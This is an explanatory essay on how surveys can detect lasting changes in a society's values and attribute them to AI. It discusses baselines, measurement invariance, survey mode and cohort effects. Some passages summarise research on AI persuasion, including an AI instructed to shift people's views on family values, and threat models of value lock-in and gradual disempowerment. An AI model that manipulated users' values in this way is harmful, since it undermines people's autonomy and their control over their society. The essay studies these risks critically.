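# Measuring long-run changes in a society's values and tracing them to AI

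## What it means to say that AI changed a society's values

A society's values are the goals and standards that its members treat as important, such as obedience, equality, achievement and tradition. They differ between countries and generations and change over time. Young people in Turkey, for example, grew more individualistic and competitive between 1989 and 1995, which Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, attributes to the country's changing economic and social conditions. Psychologists have also traced changes in values to migration, education and financial crisis. Artificial intelligence is a newer possible cause. Chatbots built on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own, spread quickly after 2022. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025 (cited in Zu, *Talking Politics with Artificial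 Intelligence*, 2026).

To say that AI changed a society's values is to make three claims: that values changed, rather than just short-lived opinions; that they changed in the population as a whole; and that the change would not have happened, or not to the same extent, without AI. Any of these can be false while the others are true.

### Values, attitudes and beliefs

A value is a goal or standard that a person holds across many situations. Shalom Schwartz developed the theory of values that most researchers now use. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), his design for the value questions of the European Social Survey, gives obedience and honesty as examples, since both can matter at work, at school, in sport, and with friends or strangers. An attitude is narrower than a value because it is a judgement about one object, such as a policy or a group.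 A belief here means a view about what is true. *Towards a Sociology of Attitudes* distinguishes attitudes, which express approval or disapproval, from statements of fact, which only describe.

Suppose a mother thinks that children should do as they are told (a value), supports a ban on phones at her son's school (an attitude), and thinks that phones lower exam marks (a belief). A chatbot points her to a study in which phones made no difference to marks. She may drop the belief, and perhaps her support for the ban, but she still thinks children should do as they are told. A pollster who had asked only about the ban would record a change, which a careless reader would mistake for a change in values.

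People also rank their values by importance. Most people favour both honesty and success, but they differ in which one they give up when the two conflict. Schwartz sorts values into ten broad types and arranges them in a circle, with compatible types side by side (security and tradition) and conflicting ones far apart (tradition and hedonism). Steinert reports that change tends to follow this circle, so that when a value gains importance, its neighbours gain too and its opposites lose. A real change in values should therefore usually reorder several of them, and a jump on only one question is suspect.

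Surveys often blur the line between values and attitudes. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart devised a short, popular questionnaire that asks people to choose among goals for their country. It classes them as materialists, who put economic and physical security first, or postmaterialists, who put freedom and self-expression first. According to Schwartz, when other researchers replaced the goal "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. Which wording produced more materialists depended on whether people were more worried about inflation or unemployment at the time. A researcher who tracked answers to the original questionnaire through a period of inflation could therefore mistake worry about prices for a change in the country's values.

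### From one person to a population

A value shift is a lasting change in how values are distributed in a population, whether in the average, the spread, or both. The change must last because people's priorities also fluctuate in the short term. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, distinguish a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during one judgement, which respond to whatever the person has just read or discussed. Steinert notes that Finnish students briefly gave more weight to security after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

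The spread matters because people's values can change a lot while the average stays the same. In this invented example, ten villagers rate the importance of tradition from 1 (not at all important) to 6 (very important), and the same ten rate it again some years later.

| Illustrative numbers | Answers | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
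| Later | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how widely answers scatter around their average. In the village, the SD has fallen by more than two thirds while the average has stayed the same, and nobody is left who cares deeply about tradition or who cares nothing for it. A country could lose a lot from this kind of narrowing, because, according to research that Steinert cites, values appear to vary more among individuals within a society than between societies.

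A society's average values can change even if nobody changes their mind, through cohort replacement: older people die and younger people with different priorities reach adulthood. A repeated cross-section, which surveys a new sample each time, can detect the shift in the average but cannot show which individuals changed. Researchers can identify those individuals with a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly.

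Researchers disagree about how much adults change. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models. In the first, people keep updating their views as new information reaches them. In the second, early experience settles their dispositions, and their later answers mostly fluctuate around a fixed point. The second model fitted somewhat better on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from an American panel that ran from 2006 to 2014, though the pattern was complex. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) criticises such work for relying on short panels. Longer panels increasingly show attitudes and values changing after major life transitions.

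If people's dispositions settle early in life, AI's effect would appear mainly among those who grew up with chatbots, and it would take decades to show up fully in the national average as younger cohorts replaced older ones. A few years of stable survey answers from adults would then be poor evidence that AI was having no effect.

### Detection, attribution and the world without AI

Climate scientists faced a similar problem earlier. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes detection from attribution. Detection means demonstrating that the climate has changed in some defined statistical sense, without establishing why. Attribution means establishing the most likely causes of that change, with a stated level of confidence.

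When applied to values, detection means showing that a change is larger than sampling error, measurement artefacts and ordinary drift would produce. Attribution means estimating how much of a detected change AI caused. This requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what the same population's values would have been without AI, or with a different AI.

The table below compares two worlds ten years after the arrival of AI. In every row, people rated the importance of obedience at 3.0 on average before AI, on a scale from 1 to 6. These numbers are also invented.

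| Illustrative numbers | World with AI | World without AI | Observed change | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI caused the whole change | 3.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| AI caused part of it | 3.5 | 3.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| The change was coming anyway | 3.5 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| AI held a change back | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The observed change is the same in the top three rows, so no survey of this society alone can distinguish them. People often forget the bottom row, where the survey finds no change even though AI has had as large an effect as in the top row. This could happen if AI systems keep their users attached to the values of the past. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) bears on this possibility with simulations of pairs of users and personal assistants in a changing society, for instance one whose population is ageing.

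Nobody can observe what a society's values would have been without AI. The IPCC faced the same obstacle with climate change, since unequivocal attribution would require controlled experiments on the climate system. It instead asks whether a detected change is consistent with the estimated response to the suspected cause and inconsistent with plausible alternatives that exclude that cause. It also warns against reading too much into a failure to detect an effect, because the effect may be weak relative to natural variability or the measure may be poorly chosen. Greenhouse gases should make some latitudes wetter and others drier, so average global rainfall can hide their influence. A national average can hide AI's influence in the same way if AI makes some groups more traditional and others less.

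A society with AI can be compared with the same society without AI or with a different AI, and the two comparisons can give different answers. A historian studying what the technology did to a country may want the first, while a regulator deciding about one company's chatbot wants the second. If every chatbot on the market leans the same way, replacing one with a rival changes people's values little, even where AI as a whole has changed them a lot.

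### How AI could move values

Persuasion in conversation gets the most attention of the ways AI could change values, and AI systems are good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experimental evidence for the claim in its title. It is less clear how often persuasion comes up in ordinary use. Zu searched 4.30 million conversations from three public datasets and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of that content was practical, with people seeking information, a draft or help with a document far more often than they stated an opinion. The users had shared their conversations or consented to their release, so the figure does not describe all users. Values also come up outside politics, such as in a quarrel with a sister or a choice between two jobs.

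AI can also influence values less visibly, through what it raises and what it leaves out. Rahman and colleagues give the example of someone with a better-paid offer in another city and a partner who would rather stay. A chatbot can lay out considerations on both sides, recommend nothing, and still devote most of its answer to the career. In their experiment, conversations with a chatbot instructed to recommend nothing briefly shifted people's priorities towards personal goals. Recommendation systems make this kind of selection on a larger scale by choosing which posts and videos people see. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing which posts appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed, without any persuasive message.

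AI-written text also reaches people who never open a chatbot, through news, advertising, school materials and letters from friends. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that machine-made stories, music and analysis can crowd out human work because they are cheaper and more personalised, and that some of this output then becomes training data for later models. *Constructive Alignment* mentions a related finding on creative work, where access to generative AI improved what individuals produced but made the collective output less diverse. Effects that users pass on to non-users are called spillovers, and they make it hard to estimate the counterfactual by comparing users with non-users.

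AI may also change people's values by changing how they live. Sahoo worries about chatbots replacing the friends, mentors and opponents with whom people work out what they care about. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) makes the milder claim that a relationship with an AI companion or assistant shapes the user's preferences because it matters to the user. Changes in work might affect values too. Steinert reports that after the global financial crisis, young Europeans moved away from values such as hedonism and towards security and tradition. If AI made jobs scarce, the same might happen even if no chatbot ever mentioned security. That shift would count as an effect of AI relative to a world without AI, but probably not relative to a world with a different chatbot.

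Some of AI's influence on values is intended and some is not. In the experiments of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers instructed an AI to change people's answers about whether their country would have fewer problems with more emphasis on traditional family ties. A government or a company could do the same. An AI thinking partner that dwells on careers does so without any such instruction. A change in values can be attributed to AI whether or not anyone intended it, but intent helps investigators because they can look for change in the intended direction, while unintended influence may run in a direction nobody thought to check.

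Even a campaign can leave the average unchanged. In those experiments, the AI argued against each participant's starting position. For people near the middle, the researchers chose the direction at random. If an AI with the same instruction were used on a whole country and persuaded both sides equally well, it would pull people towards the middle and produce something like the village above.

### Why anyone wants the measurement

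One fear is that human values will become less varied and stop changing. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which models learn people's views, repeat them with more confidence, and then learn from the people they have influenced. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users all estimate the same unknown quantity. The AI gives each user's opinion weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion weight λ₂. Users treat the AI as an independent source although its opinion already contains their own, so they count their own evidence twice. When (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group fails to reach the truth, and in simulations it settled confidently on a false answer. With a hundred users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold.

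The model concerns a question with a right answer, so it fits beliefs better than values. It also assumes that trust stays the same as the group grows, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust less in larger groups. Their evidence from real use is mixed, because the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of new versions of GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, but in some cases rose over time. These messages are also only an indirect measure of what people value.

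A graver worry is that people could lose control of their society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that as AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, it can weaken the means by which people steer them, including voting and consumer choice. Sahoo thinks culture is the most dangerous of the three because people notice when they lose a job but may feel no loss when their wants have drifted. If an AI governed a country and had also shaped its citizens' idea of good government, they could still vote it out, but they would no longer recognise its mistakes, and its approval ratings might be excellent. Sahoo argues this from theory and has no measurements to show that it is happening, which is a large part of why measurements would be useful.

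Other researchers think the worry is overblown. Simon and Altay (2025) point out in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that mass persuasion has a poor record even with huge budgets. A review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact. New information does change people's views a little, but the change seldom lasts. Simon adds, in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, that experiments on AI persuasion have paid people to take part, whereas in ordinary life a message must first get their attention. People's values should be harder to change than their votes. Steinert cites a study by Schwartz and colleagues that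 found no significant effect on people's values in Central and Eastern Europe five to six years after communism collapsed.

This is a strong case against expecting much from persuasion alone. It is a weaker case against the other routes, because adverts don't change a person's job, friends or daily habits. In one study Steinert describes, the life change that changed values most was migration from Poland to Britain. The researchers suspected this was because moving country affects so many parts of life at once.

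## Choosing the measures and fixing a baseline

An investigator who suspects that AI has changed a country's values cannot now collect a baseline for a year like 2015, so they have to rely on surveys done there years ago, with wording, samples and interviewers that someone else chose. Only a few survey programmes have repeated the same questions for long enough to help.

### The long-running surveys

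The World Values Survey (WVS) has the widest coverage. It has surveyed more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, by the Policy Institute at King's. National teams run the survey in waves about five years apart, and the current questionnaire has over 200 questions on family, work, religion, politics, trust and other topics. In South Africa, interviewers for Alexander's project *Tracking the Pulse of the People* (2022) questioned 4,000 people in seven languages in late 2024, roughly triple the usual national sample.

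The European Values Study (EVS) is its European counterpart, with waves in 1981, 1990, 1999, 2008, 2017 and 2026. Its interviews take about an hour. The EVS's *Surveys EVS* gives a target of 1,000 people per country in 1981, 1,500 in 2008 and 1,200 in 2017. Some early teams used quotas, in which interviewers look for set numbers of, say, young women. The 2008 wave was the first in which every team drew random samples, so a change between 1999 and 2008 may partly reflect the better sampling. The two programmes share a core set of questions. According to the EVS's *New dataset versions*, their joint file for 2017–2022 holds 102 surveys with more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and territories.

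The European Social Survey (ESS) has run every two years since 2002, in about 30 countries. The encyclopedia article *European Social Survey* gives its minimum effective sample as 1,500 people per country, or 800 in the smallest countries. (The effective sample is the size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision.) The General Social Survey (GSS) covers only the United States but goes back to 1972. NORC, the research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs it, avoids changing the wording of old questions.

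| Source | Coverage | Interval | People per country | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | Worldwide, since 1981 | About 5 years | About 1,500 on average in the joint file | Countries outside Europe and the US | Too few time points to date a change |
| EVS | Europe, since 1981 | About 9 years | 1,200 (2017 target) | Long European series that match the WVS | Very long gaps |
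| ESS | Mostly Europe, since 2002 | 2 years | At least 1,500 effective, fewer in small countries | Schwartz's values at short intervals | Move away from interviewers |
| GSS | United States, since 1972 | Usually 2 years | 3,309 in 2024 | Long trends in one country | Mostly attitudes; new methods since 2021 |

Any survey can include Schwartz's questionnaires. The ESS version has 21 short portraits, each of a person who cares about something, such as being creative or following customs. Respondents rate how much the person is like them on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". They never see the word "value" or have to judge a policy.

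Some people say that nearly every portrait is like them, so Schwartz advises researchers to subtract each person's average across all the portraits from their scores. Suppose Ana scores tradition at 5 and averages 5 overall, while Ben scores tradition at 4 and averages 3. Ana's raw score is higher, but tradition matters more to Ben relative to his other values. Of the measures here, the adjusted scores come closest to the ranking of values that the theory describes.

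For a European country, the ESS is the natural first choice. An investigator in the United States will probably start from the GSS, and in most other countries the WVS is the only long series. All of these programmes normally survey new people in each round, but the Dutch WVS has a panel element that allows comparisons of the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026 (Boukes, *World Value Survey*).

### Building an index

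A single answer is a poor measure of a value, because people misread questions and news stories can influence their answers. Researchers usually combine several answers into an index. The emancipative values index, created by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart, is one of the most influential. It measures how far people want authority over their own lives and grant the same freedom to others. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) lists its twelve WVS questions, which fall into four parts.

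The table shows a slightly simplified scoring of one invented respondent, with each answer converted to a number from 0 (least emancipative) to 1 (most).

| Part | Question | Illustrative answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Independence is an important quality in a child | Chosen | 1 |
| | Imagination is an important quality in a child | Not chosen | 0 |
| | Obedience is an important quality in a child | Not chosen | 1 |
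| Choice | Is divorce acceptable? (1 to 10) | 7 | 0.67 |
| | Is abortion acceptable? (1 to 10) | 4 | 0.33 |
| | Is homosexuality acceptable? (1 to 10) | 4 | 0.33 |
| Equality | Education matters more for a boy than a girl | Disagree | 0.67 |
| | Men should come first when jobs are scarce | Disagree | 1 |
| | Men make better political leaders | Disagree | 0.67 |
| Voice | National goal: protecting freedom of speech | Second choice | 0.5 |
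| | National goal: more say in government decisions | Not chosen | 0 |
| | National goal: more say at work and in the community | First choice | 1 |

Averaging the three scores in each part then gives 0.67 for autonomy, 0.44 for choice, 0.78 for equality and 0.50 for voice. The average of the four parts is 0.60, and a country's score is the average over its respondents.

If the country's score rises from 0.60 to 0.65, all four parts may have risen by 0.05, or choice may have risen by 0.20 while the others stayed the same. If choice rose by 0.20 and voice fell by 0.20, the index would not change. An investigator looking for AI's influence should therefore track the four parts separately and, where possible, the twelve questions.

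The parts also don't all measure values. Wanting children to be obedient is a value in the sense used here, but a judgement about divorce is an attitude, which a new law or a television drama might change. The voice score uses the same kind of national goals as Inglehart's older questionnaire and is also sensitive to inflation.

### When the words stay the same and the meaning moves

A survey question can keep the same wording and still come to measure something different. A father who chose independence as a quality to encourage in children in 2017 might have pictured a girl who walks to school alone and makes up her own mind, while in 2027 he might picture one who writes her essays without a chatbot. More parents might then choose independence, and the autonomy score would rise even though no more of them wanted children who question authority. This example is invented, but the word "democracy"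 already causes a similar problem in comparisons between countries. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* discusses Kirsch and Welzel's finding that in most autocracies where people say they support democracy, they partly mean something else by it, such as military rule or government by religious leaders.

A set of questions has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups or at different times. The usual test treats each answer as a product of the underlying value:

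average answer = a + b × average value

Here *b* is how strongly the answer responds to the value, and *a* is the level of the answer when the value stands at zero. Researchers then check three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

- **Configural invariance:** the same questions hang together in every group, so that people who score high on one tend to score high on the others.
- **Metric invariance:** each question also has the same *b* in every group. Researchers can then compare how strongly the value goes with other things, such as income.
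- **Scalar invariance:** each question also has the same *a*. Only then can researchers safely compare averages, which is what anyone looking for a value shift wants to do.

For example, if *a* is 0.50, *b* is 0.20 and the average value is 1 in 2017, the average answer to the independence question is 0.70. If the new worry about essays raises *a* to 0.56 by 2027, the average answer rises to 0.76, even though parents' desire for autonomous children has not changed.

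The other questions can help reveal the problem. If parents really had come to want more autonomy for children, the answers about imagination and obedience should have changed too. If only the answers about independence changed, that question's *a* has probably shifted. The researcher can then let *a* vary for that question and rely on the others, which many methodologists accept if at least half the questions still behave alike. But the test can't detect a drift in which the meaning of every question shifts in the same direction by a matching amount, because the answers then look exactly as they would after a real change in values. AI could plausibly cause such a drift because it touches schooling, work and private life all at once. To detect it, interviewers would have to ask people what they took the questions to mean, ideally at the baseline as well as later.

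### The dispute over emancipative values

Welzel's index has been central to a long argument about these tests. In 2016, Alemán and Woods concluded from WVS data for 1981 to 2014 that the survey's value measures were mostly not comparable across countries, except among a few rich Western ones. Sokolov points out that they used only eleven of the twelve questions and four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, so he tested the index across all ten. It failed even the configural condition. In every zone, at least one question had a weak, statistically insignificant or negative connection to its part of the index. Under a more lenient test that tolerates small differences, only choice, the part about divorce, abortion and homosexuality, held up across all the countries.

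Welzel and Inglehart had already replied to this sort of criticism in 2016. The tests assume that one underlying value produces all the answers, which should therefore correlate. Welzel and Inglehart treat the twelve answers as components that together make up the index. A measure of prosperity might add up income, schooling and housing, and it would not be a bad measure merely because some well-educated people live in small flats. They also say that the index describes societies, and that its parts correlate much more strongly across societies than across individuals.

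Welzel and colleagues added a mathematical argument in 2021 and restated it in *Against the Mainstream* (2023). Answer scales have ends, so a country's answers can bunch up at one of them. If 96 people in 100 give homosexuality the lowest possible score, that answer hardly varies, so it can barely correlate with the answer about divorce, even if everybody understands both questions perfectly. The correlation will look much stronger in a country where answers are spread across the scale. The test then fails because the two countries have different averages, a difference the survey was meant to measure. Welzel and colleagues would judge an index by whether it predicts what theory says it should.

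In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) object that Welzel's team never properly justified treating the answers as ingredients. They add that statistical methods for ordered answer categories can already deal with scales that have ends. Their most serious objection is that the proposed alternative is circular, because a researcher checking whether an index predicts, say, support for democracy equally well everywhere must already assume that the scores are comparable.

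Meuleman and colleagues seem to me to have the stronger argument, because the index failed even under Sokolov's method, which was designed for ordered categories. But the warning about the ends of scales still matters, particularly for anyone following one country over time. As acceptance of homosexuality nears the top of the scale, further increases cannot show up, and the test may fail even though no word has changed its meaning.

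If a country's *a* in the formula above is constant, it drops out when the earlier average is subtracted from the later one, leaving *b* times the change in the value. Two countries whose levels cannot be compared may therefore still have comparable changes, as long as *b* is the same in both and neither country's *a* has drifted. Sokolov's result is a more serious problem than differences in *a*, because it suggests that the index measures different things in different parts of the world. A rise of 0.05 in Sweden might not mean the same as a rise of 0.05 in Egypt. The index is a reasonable tool for following one country whose questions pass the test over time. Comparisons between distant countries should rest on the choice component or on single questions, though the choice component consists entirely of attitudes.

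### Replacing the interviewer

A series can also break when a survey switches from interviews to forms that people fill in themselves. This change in survey mode affects who takes part and what they are willing to admit.

*Responding as Expected?* (Szeitl, Ságvári and Messing, 2026) compares ESS interviews held in Hungary in 2021 with a survey there in autumn 2022 in which people answered the same questions alone, online or on paper. Both surveys used random samples, weighted to match the population in age, gender and education.

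| Hungary, % of respondents | Interviewer, 2021 | Self-completion, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow no immigrants from poorer countries outside Europe | 41.6 | 18.2 |
| Agree strongly that gay people should live as they wish | 13.3 | 26.6 |

An earlier pair of Hungarian surveys shows much the same gaps. Szeitl and colleagues suspect that people facing an interviewer adapted their answers to the government's hostile rhetoric about both groups. They cannot separate this from differences in who took part, or rule out some real change, since the surveys were a year apart. But the self-completion fieldwork ended in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If it had taken place a year later, the halving of measured opposition to immigration might have been mistaken for an effect of chatbots.

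No standard correction can remove such gaps, because they differ between countries. In a brief look at eight other countries that dropped interviewers during the pandemic, Szeitl and colleagues found that self-completion answers were generally more intolerant than the earlier series. In Germany, one of the eight, Schanze, Hahn and colleagues found only small differences in the sample's make-up and in how people responded (*Switching a Face-to-Face Survey to Self-Completion in Germany*, 2026). Mode may also disturb the tests of invariance, which depend on how answers to different questions correlate. *Experimental evidence on the effect of mixed-mode survey designs on item measurement* (2026) notes that there is much less evidence about mode effects on these relationships than on averages.

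The big surveys are changing how they collect answers in the same years that chatbots are spreading. The GSS interviewed people in person until 2018. The 2021 survey was mainly online, and since 2022 people have answered in person, online or occasionally by phone. NORC's *What's New in 2024* asks researchers to warn readers that changes since 2021 may come from the new methods. The ESS relied on interviewers everywhere until the pandemic, when nine countries switched to self-completion. From Round 13, in 2027–28, every country will use it. *The European Values Study 2017* reports that the EVS tried self-completion in six countries in 2017.

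When a change of method breaks a series, survey teams can repair it by running the old and new methods side by side. Round 12 of the European Social Survey, which began in September 2025, does this in most countries by interviewing half the sample in person and having the other half fill in the questionnaire themselves. *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round* (Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece, 2026) reports that 28 of the 31 expected countries chose this design, while Cyprus, Israel and Latvia went straight to self-completion. The example below uses invented averages for the importance of tradition to show how the repair works.

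| Illustrative numbers | Interviewer | Self-completion |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.2 | |
| 2025 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 2027 | | 3.7 |

The real rise from 2023 to 2027 is 0.2, made up of 0.1 from 2023 to 2025, measured by interviewers, and 0.1 from 2025 to 2027, measured by self-completion. A direct comparison of 2023 with 2027 would give 0.5, because it would include the 0.3 gap between the two methods. That gap appears in the 2025 sample, where each half was measured by a different method. Both halves describe the same population at the same time, so the difference between them comes from the method.

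The repair relies on an estimate of the gap, which has sampling error. ESRC's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026) gives a British target of 1,113 people per method for Round 12. With simple random samples of that size, the estimated gap has a margin of error of about ±0.08 SD, which adds to the uncertainty of every comparison across the break. An effect of AI smaller than that would be very hard to detect. The repair also assumes that the gap stays the same in later years. If Szeitl and colleagues are right that Hungarians were deferring to official rhetoric, a new government could quickly change the gap.

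Self-completion raises two further problems for tracing changes in values to AI. People answering alone can ask a chatbot for help, which a later section covers. Hanson and colleagues report that, in many countries, self-completion over-represents highly educated people and under-represents less educated people even more than interviews do. Highly educated people probably use chatbots more, so the new method may tilt the sample towards the people AI has most affected. Round 13 will also bring AI into the questionnaire itself, because national teams will work with an extra draft translation from a language model.

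The GSS used a somewhat different bridge in 2022 and 2024, when NORC randomly chose which method to offer each person first. The documentation page *modesequence* lists 1,511 people offered an interview first in 2024 and 1,798 offered the web first. Only the first offer is random, since people who ignore it can still answer another way. Comparing people who actually used the web with those who saw an interviewer would therefore mix the effect of the method with differences between the people. NORC advises against analysing a single method on its own, but *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* offers separate weights that make each method's respondents match the population on the same characteristics. Such weights can correct for education or age, but not for a reluctance to talk to strangers.

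### Dating the baseline

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the obvious dividing line. Most of WVS wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022, falls before it, but the final version of the wave includes Indian data from 2023. An investigator should therefore go by the date of each country's fieldwork rather than the wave number.

Wave 8 began in January 2024, so it falls entirely after ChatGPT's release, but it is far from finished. The Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* gives 2024–2026 as the planned period, but Alexander expects completion only by the end of 2028. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses a provisional release from April 2026, which covers 40,960 people from 24 countries, including the United States, Japan, Nigeria, Indonesia and Egypt. Fieldwork began in 2024 in sixteen of these countries and in 2025 in the other eight. Nobody has yet tested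 whether the translated questions are equivalent. In this release, 4,730 people, more than one in ten, said they had not heard of AI at all, so in some places a survey date after ChatGPT's release is a poor guide to people's exposure to AI.

Most of Europe will be surveyed later still. The European Values Study (EVS) will take the lead there in 2026–2028 under an agreement with the WVS (European Values Study 2023), and a joint data file will then cover 2024–2028. Where both teams are active, they may divide the work, with at least 1,200 people answering each questionnaire. The EVS's *Survey 2026* reports that fieldwork began in the first country in December 2025 and that others follow through 2026. The new questionnaire keeps the questions in the long series and adds topics from European Union policy. Britain plans its next WVS survey for 2026, with a random sample.

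The pandemic makes the last years before ChatGPT an awkward baseline. Britain's previous WVS survey took place in 2022, just after Covid-19. Like the attacks of 2001, the pandemic may have made security more important to people for a while. Suppose the importance of security in some country stood at 4.2 in 2018, 4.6 in 2021 and 4.3 in 2025 (illustrative numbers). It has fallen by 0.3 since 2021 but risen by 0.1 since 2018. Both figures are accurate, but most of the fall is recovery from the pandemic, and a careless investigator would attribute it to AI. Lockdowns also disrupted the surveys themselves, pushing the GSS online and forcing nine ESS countries to do without interviewers.

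For most of Europe, comparing ESS Round 9 (2018–19, before the pandemic) with Round 11 (2023–24, after ChatGPT's release) avoids both the change of method and the worst of the pandemic. Interviewers conducted both rounds nearly everywhere, though Czechia used self-completion in Round 11. The University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 Data Now Available* (2025) announced the complete Round 11 data for 31 countries in November. The comparison cannot show much about lasting effects, because people had been using chatbots for only a year or so by Round 11.

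None of these baselines is free of AI. By 2017 Facebook and YouTube had been using recommendation algorithms for years, and the Facebook experiment described earlier suggests that these could influence users. A comparison that starts in 2017 can at best show what chatbots and other newer systems added. Measuring the effect of AI as a whole requires a baseline from before ranked feeds became common. For Europe that means the early ESS rounds or the EVS wave of 2008, and for the United States the GSS of the same period. However, the financial crisis, the spread of smartphones and the pandemic all lie between those surveys and the present, and any of them could have changed people's values too.

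## Detecting a shift and ruling out ordinary causes

When a later survey repeats a baseline survey's questions and methods, the results almost always differ at least slightly, even where AI has had no effect. Each survey samples different people, so some of the difference is due to chance. The population also changes as old people die and young people come of age, and societies were already changing long before chatbots existed.

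### How large a change a survey can detect

Suppose half the adults in a country say obedience is an important quality in a child. A survey questions 1,200 adults before ChatGPT's release and a new sample of 1,200 some years later. The numbers are illustrative.

If researchers drew both samples purely at random, each result would typically miss the true figure by about 1.4 percentage points. This typical miss is the standard error. Real surveys are less precise, because interviewers often visit several homes in the same neighbourhood, where people tend to think alike, and because researchers give extra weight to groups that rarely take part. The design effect measures the loss. It is the factor by which the sampling variance (the square of the standard error) exceeds that of a purely random sample of the same size. With a design effect of 1.5, the 1,200 respondents are worth only 1,200 /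 1.5 = 800, and the calculation goes as follows:

- standard error of one wave: 50 / √800 = 1.77 points
- standard error of the change between two waves: 1.77 × √2 = 2.5 points
- smallest statistically significant change: 1.96 × 2.5 ≈ 5 points
- change that the survey would detect 80% of the time: 2.8 × 2.5 = 7 points

By the usual convention, a change is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Sampling error can shrink a measured change as easily as enlarge it, so if the real change were exactly 5 points, the measured one would fall short of the 5-point threshold about half the time. The real change therefore has to be 7 points for the survey to detect it reliably.

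Smaller changes quickly become expensive to find, because halving the change quadruples the sample.

| Real change (illustrative) | People per wave, new sample each time | People in a panel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 1,200 | 480 |
| 5 points | 2,350 | 940 |
| 3 points | 6,500 | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 14,700 | 5,900 |

The last column assumes that people's answers in the two waves correlate at 0.6. Subtracting one wave from the other then cancels much of what is particular to each respondent, so the variance of the change is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 times what separate samples would give. But panel members drop out, and being asked the same questions again can alter their answers. A panel that began in 2018 also contains nobody who turned 18 in 2025, unless the researchers add new members.

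No big value survey samples anything like 14,700 people in one country, so a single country's results can rarely rule out a small shift. If a measure rises by 1 point between the two samples of 1,200, the real change could be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. That result would not support a claim that AI had left the country's values unchanged.

It is just as easy to detect a shift that didn't happen. The World Values Survey (WVS) asks more than 200 questions, and even if no values had changed, about ten would show a significant change at the usual 5% threshold. Someone who looks through all of them for signs of AI will find some. Researchers can guard against this by writing down, before they look at the data, which answers they expect to change and in which direction.

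### When nobody changes their mind

Support for a value can fall without anyone changing their mind, because young adults with different values replace people who die. In a hypothetical country of 10,000 adults, 150 (1.5%) die each year and 150 people turn 18. Of those who die, 105 (70%) thought obedience was important, compared with 75 (50%) of those who turn 18. The number of adults who think obedience is important therefore falls by 30 in a year, or 0.3% of all adults.

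This cohort replacement lowers the average by 0.3 points a year. The survey above would almost certainly miss the resulting 1.5-point drop over five years, but it would probably detect the 6-point drop over 20 years. An investigator who overlooked cohort replacement might then assume that people had changed their minds and look for a cause.

Researchers can estimate how much generational replacement contributes to a shift without a panel by following birth cohorts. They compare people born in the 1960s in the earlier survey with a new sample of people born in the 1960s in the later one, and do the same for the other decades. If support for obedience has fallen by 5 points in ten years and replacement accounts for 3, the other 2 come from people who changed their answers. Migration complicates this estimate because immigrants join every birth cohort and may have quite different values.

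### Age, period and cohort

Comparing people by birth year can mislead, because people's values may change simply as they grow older. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people's values shifted predictably with age. Social scientists therefore distinguish three influences. An age effect comes with a stage of life in any era. A period effect, such as that of a war, affects everyone alive at the time. A cohort effect is specific to people who grew up in particular years. AI could cause a period effect, a cohort effect or both.

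The following table gives the share of people who think obedience important in two surveys.

| Illustrative numbers | Age 20 | Age 40 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 30% | 40% | 50% |

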